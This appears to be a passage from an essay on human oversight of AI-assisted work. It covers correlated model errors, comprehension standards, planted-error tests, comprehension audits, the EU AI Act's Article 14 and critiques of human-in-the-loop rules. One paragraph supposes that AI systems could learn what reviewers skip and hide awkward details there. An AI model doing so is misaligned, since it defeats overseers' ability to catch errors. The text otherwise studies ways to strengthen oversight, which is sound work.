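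Hill's *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* makes the objection that matters most for oversight. We tolerate the hidden part of human thinking because long experience has taught us roughly what it produces. That hidden thinking is stable, similar from person to person and comparatively safe. Human prejudice, for example, does great harm, but in forms we have learned to look for. An AI system's prejudices may take new forms. If so, it could be as transparent as a person and still pose more risk. It would then be fair to ask more of AI, just as we ask more of a new drug than of one doctors have prescribed for fifty years.

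### Errors in many places at once

The similarity of AI systems may be a more immediate danger for oversight than the diversity and rapid change that Hill describes. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), Kleinberg and Raghavan showed formally in 2021 that a shared scoring rule can look best to each institution that adopts it and still leave society worse off than noisy, independent evaluators would. *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (2025) applies the same idea to courts.

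Suppose 100 town councils receive the same contract, which contains a harmful clause. Each council has a reviewer with a 30% chance of noticing it. If the reviewers work independently, about 30 of them will notice, and they can warn the other councils. Now suppose all 100 councils use one AI system with an 80% chance of noticing. The average council is much better protected, but there is a 20% chance that every council signs without warning. Testing each council's detection rate would show the improvement but not the risk that all of them fail together.

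Using several companies' AI systems helps less than one might hope, because different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more errors, even when different companies had made them. Some of this overlap may be harmless, since good models will agree on a supposed error if the official answer is itself mistaken. But the study also found that a model grading weaker models overrated them, because it marked shared mistakes as correct. Any institution that uses one AI system to check another may therefore miss errors that both systems make.

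*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) asked three companies' models, all now outdated, to forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 in earlier research on human forecasters. This comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because Spiro measured error as the forecast minus the outcome. By that measure, two forecasters who answered 50% to everything would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any particular blind spot. Spiro found no sign that the models had influenced human forecasts after ChatGPT's release, but the test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the estimated size.

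Volume is a simpler problem. If an office misses 70% of bad applications and receives 100 of them a year, it approves 70. If AI makes applications so easy to write that the office receives 1,000 bad ones, it approves 700 at the same detection rate, and the courts or journalists who used to catch some of the 70 have ten times as much to look through.

AI systems might also exploit what overseers overlook. A human author can already hide a bad provision on page 400, but has only a rough idea of what each reader skips. In the feedback loop that Mitchell and colleagues fear, an AI system could learn this in detail. If reviewers never query standard paragraphs, for instance, training could favour putting awkward details there. This is still only a possibility, but it would make past detection rates a poor guide to future ones, because they come from documents whose authors had not adapted so closely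 to their readers.

### AI as a questioner, and rules that apply only to AI

These objections count against keeping the old standard when AI does more of the work, but not against using AI for oversight. Caputo makes a good case that AI could raise comprehension well above the baseline. The US government recently took three years to revise one number, the limit on fine particles in the air. The agency had to deal with 700,000 comments, and its explanation ran to 200 pages. Few judges or members of Congress can work through such a record. An AI system could find the assumptions that the conclusion depends on and answer a judge's questions about them, cheaply enough for far more people to ask.

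Caputo would require agencies to document each AI system's purpose, tests and versions, and to hold a new public process for some updates. Courts would defer to an agency only if it had audited its systems properly. This would replace some of the trust that courts used to place in experts, though a judge who accepted an audit without understanding it would be in much the same position as Stevens.

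The last reply concerns rules that apply only to AI. Hardoon (2026), in *The 'human exception' in AI governance*, complains that companies demand full transcripts and constant monitoring from AI agents in call centres, but judge people who take the same calls mainly by occasional samples and a supervisor's opinion. Hardoon wants the same measurable standard for both, which would mean examining people much more closely and even monitoring them for fatigue. Constant monitoring of judges or legislators would be intrusive and could threaten their independence. Occasional tests with planted errors would reveal much of the same information with less intrusion and less risk to their independence.

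Hardoon's complaint is still serious, because a strict rule for AI alone can protect the worst human practice. Suppose a judge who uses AI to look for gaps in a warrant application must write a page explaining how she checked its findings, while a judge who works alone may approve the application in 40 seconds without explanation. Busy judges will stop using the AI system, including those it would have warned about the missing name on a warrant. A rule that required both judges to identify the facts that justify the search would not push them towards the less careful method.

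## Setting a comprehension standard for AI-assisted oversight

A rule that treats judges alike whether or not they use AI still has to specify how well they must understand what they approve. An institution could base the required level on past practice, on the harm a missed error could do, or on the best result that people and AI can achieve together. These three approaches can place very different demands on the same reviewer.

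### What each standard demands

A *parity standard* requires AI-assisted oversight to do at least as well as oversight did before AI. Few people openly defend it. Even Coglianese and Lai want an improvement on current human practice. Similarly, Green (2021) argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that an agency should not bring an algorithm into its staff's decisions without evidence that human oversight of it works and that the algorithm improves those decisions.

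A *fixed standard* sets the required level of understanding by the harm at stake, regardless of how well people understood what they approved before AI. Lin and colleagues want a minimum level for each field and role. Someone below it can still approve work but can no longer oversee it. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) would require a more detailed justification of decision-makers' understanding for higher-stakes decisions.

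A *best-attainable standard* requires the most that people and AI can achieve together. *Keeping an Eye on AI* describes three increasingly demanding levels of effective oversight. At the first level, people take over when the AI system fails. At the second, they find its errors. At the third, people and AI do better together than either would alone. The paper does not say that every institution must reach the third level.

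Suppose a hospital reviewer used to catch 29% of the errors in other people's orders, the same share that the BMJ's reviewers caught in their first test paper. An AI checker catches 60% alone, and the two together catch 75%. The hospital decides it can accept missing 80% of the errors in stationery orders but only 10% of those in chemotherapy doses. All these figures except the 29% are invented.

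| Standard | Stationery orders: errors to catch | Chemotherapy doses: errors to catch |
|---|---|---|
| Parity | 29% | 29% |
| Fixed | 20% | 90% |
| Best attainable | 75% | 75% |

For stationery, the fixed standard lets the reviewer do worse than before, which is sensible if she has more important things to check. For chemotherapy, it requires more than she and the AI checker can achieve, so the hospital would have to add another check. Parity doesn't distinguish between a wrong dose and the wrong envelopes, and in this example neither does the best-attainable standard. The best-attainable standard also rises whenever AI improves, so a hospital that met it last year might fail it this year without having changed anything.

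The reviewer could catch 60% of errors by forwarding the AI checker's list, so none of these rates measures her own understanding. Forwarding the list may be enough if the hospital only wants to stop bad orders. If she must also explain decisions to patients, or take over when the checker fails, the hospital needs a separate requirement for what she can do unaided.

### Per item or in total

A parity standard must also specify whether to hold constant the share of flawed items that reviewers catch or the number that pass. Suppose an office receives 1,000 items a year, of which 100 are flawed, and its reviewers catch 29 of the flawed items and pass the other 71. If AI triples both the volume and the number of flawed items, and reviewers still catch 29%, 213 of the 300 flawed items will pass. To hold the total at 71, reviewers would have to catch 229 of the 300, or about 76%.

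Tripling is realistic, because the amount of code that regular contributors submitted to open-source AI projects nearly tripled in just over two years. If the number of flawed items grows by a factor of *v*, the detection rate that keeps the number missed constant is 1 − 0.71/*v*.

| Flawed items received | Flawed items that pass at 29% | Detection rate needed to let only 71 pass |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 71 | 29% |
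| 200 | 142 | 65% |
| 300 | 213 | 76% |
| 1,000 | 710 | 93% |

Hiring more reviewers would be an expensive way to reach 76%. If four independent reviewers each had a 29% chance of catching a flaw, all four would miss about 76 of the 300 flawed items, so the office would catch only about 75%. With three times as many items and four reviews for each instead of one, that would take twelve times as much reviewing. Even keeping the rate at 29% may be difficult if the same staff have a third of the time for each item.

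Whether to measure the rate of flawed approvals or their total number depends on who bears the harm and what the extra items are worth. If reviewers never refuse a sound item, 7.3% of approved items are flawed both before and after the tripling. Someone who buys one approved product runs the same risk as before, and may benefit from having three times as many to choose from. But a court or repair team that deals with the failures must handle three times as many, and the public faces three times as many if each failure harms bystanders. A "no worse than before" rule must specify which figure to use, because otherwise an institution can report whichever looks better.

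### Planting errors in live work

An institution could check whether it meets a standard by putting known errors into its reviewers' ordinary work. Airports already do something similar. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes Threat Image Projection, which adds realistic but fictional threats to X-ray images at unpredictable intervals. Screeners learn immediately whether they spotted each one. The EDPS recommends the technique for keeping people attentive when real problems are rare, but gives no figures for how much it improves detection.

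Similarly, a hospital could add a prescription to a pharmacist's queue for an invented patient, with ten times the right dose. Someone would have to know which prescriptions were tests and stop them before anyone prepared the medicine. Courts would need to be especially careful, because an approved test application could send the police to a real address.

Measuring a detection rate precisely requires many planted errors. If a reviewer catches 29% of 20 errors, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 49%, which is too wide to distinguish a good reviewer from a poor one. If an office catches the same share of 400 errors spread across its reviewers, the interval runs from about 25% to 33%. An institution can therefore find out whether an office meets a standard much sooner than it can find out whether one person does.

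The planted errors should include some that the AI checker is known to miss, because errors it catches show little about what the reviewer adds. Testers should also count how often reviewers object to sound items. Reviewers may catch a larger share of errors than they would in an office without such tests, because planting makes errors more common and people probably search harder when they expect to find something. This extra vigilance is welcome as long as the tests continue.

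Reviewing a sample of decisions afterwards is a simpler alternative to planting errors. The EDPS warns that a bad decision may already have caused harm by then, and that people whose cases are not in the sample get no correction. Reviewers also have to work out which sampled decisions were wrong, whereas testers know where they planted the errors.

### Questions without AI help

Planted errors show whether a reviewer noticed a problem, but not whether she could explain it. Lin and colleagues propose testing overseers without AI help on three abilities: finding contradictions and unsupported steps in an AI system's output, rebuilding the reasoning behind it, and recognising when a case should go to someone else. A doctor, for example, might check a chart with planted errors and then list possible diagnoses without an AI summary. Overseers would not need to be able to do the whole job by hand.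 A programmer who forgot a language's exact syntax could still pass by explaining what the program assumes and how it could fail.

Lin and colleagues hold that strength in one ability cannot make up for weakness in another. An examiner who accepted this would judge by the lowest score rather than the average. Someone who scores 90, 90 and 20 out of 100 on three abilities averages 67, but may be unable to tell when to stop and ask for help.

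Lin and colleagues don't specify how much understanding is enough. They argue that oversight often collapses below a threshold, but they haven't measured this, and the decline may well be gradual. A minimum can still be useful in that case, just as a driving test needs a pass mark even though drivers slightly below it are almost as safe as those slightly above.

Lin and colleagues give employers three options when overseers fall below the minimum: change how the AI system works with them, narrow their role or add a second review, or give the responsibility to people who can handle it. They object to leaving someone accountable for work that their job makes impossible to understand.

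Barrett and colleagues would have the decision-maker write a statement claiming to understand enough to make the decision, listing what he or she does not understand and saying whether those gaps matter. Tests would then check whether the decision-maker can explain the case for the decision, reason about it, predict what would happen, challenge it and revise it. Barrett and colleagues applied the method to an invented company that wants an AI agent to write software for robots that work alongside people. They devised the tests, but nobody has taken them. Without the tests, the claim to understand would be only a self-report, though the admitted gaps would be more credible than the claim.

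### A comprehension audit, step by step

The most detailed procedure for questioning people without AI help is the *comprehension audit*, which Bodkin and colleagues propose for companies that develop the most advanced AI. It examines the people who directed a piece of work and accepted the results, even if AI did almost all of it. For example, it could examine four engineers who used AI agents to change how their company filters its training data.

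The auditors, preferably from outside the company, first learn how it works. They need expert knowledge of the field and access to code, plans and records. They may select the engineers' change at random, because it is important, or because warning signs, such as a lack of review comments, suggest that nobody looked at it closely. They prepare without telling the engineers. If the records suggest that the engineers understood their work, the auditors may drop the audit with a written explanation, unless they selected the change at random.

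The engineers then get short notice of a meeting. Bodkin and colleagues don't say how many days, but the notice should be too short for the engineers to learn what they hadn't understood. If the meeting isn't held in time, the work stops until it is.

The meeting resembles a thesis defence and might last up to 90 minutes. The engineers may use AI tools to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or produce answers. They must disclose anything they learned only after finishing the work, because the auditors want to know what the engineers understood when they accepted it. The auditors can depart from their prepared questions to expose rehearsed answers.

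At least one engineer must be able to answer each question about the design, the code and the process in depth. Good familiarity with the results is enough. Nobody has to explain a neural network's behavior beyond what experts in the field know.

The auditors give one of three grades:

- **Pass:** the engineers understood every part the auditors examined well enough, though they may have minor gaps.
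- **Conditional pass:** they did not understand a less critical part, and a manager has a deadline to fix this.
- **Failure:** they did not understand something important, or had gaps throughout an important part.

After a failure, the company must pause every release that depends on the change, including internal releases, until the auditors verify that someone understands it. An appeal doesn't lift the pause. If a department fails repeatedly, it loses permission to release anything, and the company must withdraw the affected releases.

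The grade measures understanding, not the quality of the work. In one of two invented cases from Bodkin and colleagues, a team takes a shortcut under deadline pressure but still passes because it can explain the system, including the part it put off.

### How many audits are enough

Auditors can examine only a small share of a company's work. If a quarter of all pieces of work would fail an audit, each randomly chosen piece has a 75% chance of passing, and the chance that 17 in a row pass is 0.75 to the power of 17, or about 0.75%. Auditing 17 pieces therefore gives a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only one piece in twenty would fail, it takes 90 audits to reach the same 99% chance, because 0.95 to the power of 90 is just under 1%.

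| Share of work that would fail | Audits for a 90% chance of finding a failure | Audits for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 9 | 17 |
| 10% | 22 | 44 |
| 5% | 45 | 90 |

Finding one failure is a modest goal, because even if all 17 audits end in a pass, the true failure rate could be as high as 16% (at 95% confidence). The calculation assumes that auditors recognise every team that does not understand its work. If they recognise only half, 17 audits have a 90% chance of finding a failure only if at least a quarter of the work should fail. Bodkin and colleagues suggest using warning signs to choose some of the audits when failures are rare. This should reveal problems sooner, but only the random audits can be used to estimate how common the problems are.

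### Cost, cramming and scapegoats

Nobody has piloted comprehension audits. Bodkin and colleagues propose a three-month pilot of 22 audits, which would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of the company's. At about 45 auditor hours each, 90 audits in a quarter would keep eight auditors busy full-time. A leading AI company could afford that, although it might struggle to find eight qualified people who do not depend on it for work. A town council could not, and would do better with a few planted errors and a short conversation.

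The pilot could also be hard to interpret. Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that finding no gaps could mean either that the staff understand their work well or that the audits are useless. The pilot could test this by including a few volunteers who had spent only a day studying someone else's work. If the auditors passed them too, the audit would not be measuring what it should.

People might also cram for the meeting or secretly use AI to answer. The short notice and follow-up questions make this harder but not impossible. Some cramming would be useful. If the possibility of an audit leads engineers to study their own work before accepting it, it has served the audit's purpose. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked an automated system more carefully. Cramming after the engineers have accepted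 the work is more of a problem, because it hides that nobody understood the work at the time.

The objection about scapegoating is harder to answer. Employees may fail because their managers gave them more AI output than anyone could follow. Bodkin and colleagues would ban using the results in discipline or performance reviews, judge the team as a whole and make an executive responsible for fixing a failure. But a manager whose release is on hold will know which engineer could not answer. The ban would be more convincing if auditors also reported how much work each person had to approve, so that the remedy could be a smaller workload.

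### What the EU's AI Act requires

The law requires much less. The best-known rule is Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which covers human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, analysed the European Commission's draft, which required overseers to be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, and override or stop it. The final Act, adopted in 2024, likewise requires developers to design these systems so that overseers can understand their capabilities and limitations, but Bodkin and colleagues note that it does not specify well how thorough this understanding must be.

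Article 14 concerns understanding of the AI system, which is different from understanding the work the overseer approves. A benefits officer might know that an AI system often overlooks irregular income, and know how to reject its recommendations, but still approve a refusal without knowing anything about the applicant. A design duty also ensures only that overseers can understand the system, and someone would have to test them to find out whether they do.

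Laux found that the draft required overseers to be competent without saying what qualifications they needed, and left much of the detail to future technical standards. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review. Standards bodies and regulators could use the delay to decide how to test overseers.

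### Why requiring a human is not enough

Many rules require even less than Article 14. Green examined 41 laws, proposals, guidance documents and other policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, a restriction an agency can avoid by having someone click "approve". Fourteen emphasised that people keep their discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely.

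Green argues that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect of them. Police in London, for example, thought a facial recognition system's matches were correct three times as often as they were. Green also argues that requiring human oversight makes a faulty system look safe and shifts the blame to whoever operates it. After Detroit police arrested the wrong man because of a false match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigators, despite having said that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

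Overseers who understand a mistake may still be unable to correct it. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers were formally allowed to override it, but the EDPS reports that they had too much work and too little training, and that some managers discouraged or banned overrides. An adviser could therefore have passed a comprehension test and still have had to approve the wrong category.

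Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, call the underlying mistake the "MABA-MABA trap", after lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Lawmakers see a weakness in an algorithm and add a person who is supposed to be good at that task, without considering how the two will work together. During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, operators mistakenly uncovered the reactor core. Their instruments showed an open valve as closed, and no instrument measured whether water covered the core. Testing the operators on nuclear physics would not have given them this information. Crootof and colleagues therefore want lawmakers to regulate the person, the machine and the organisation around them as one system, and to define the person's role. Someone whose job is to correct errors needs to understand much more than someone who is there only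 to slow the process.

Green would require agencies to justify an algorithm in writing before they use it, with evidence that the planned human oversight works, and then have the justification approved in a public, democratic review. An agency could provide part of that evidence by planting errors in a trial run and publishing how many its staff caught. But the people who approve the justification would be overseers too, and they might not read it, just as many legislators do not read the bills they vote on. A two-page report with the detection rate near the top would be more likely to inform them than a 300-page file of the kind company directors receive.
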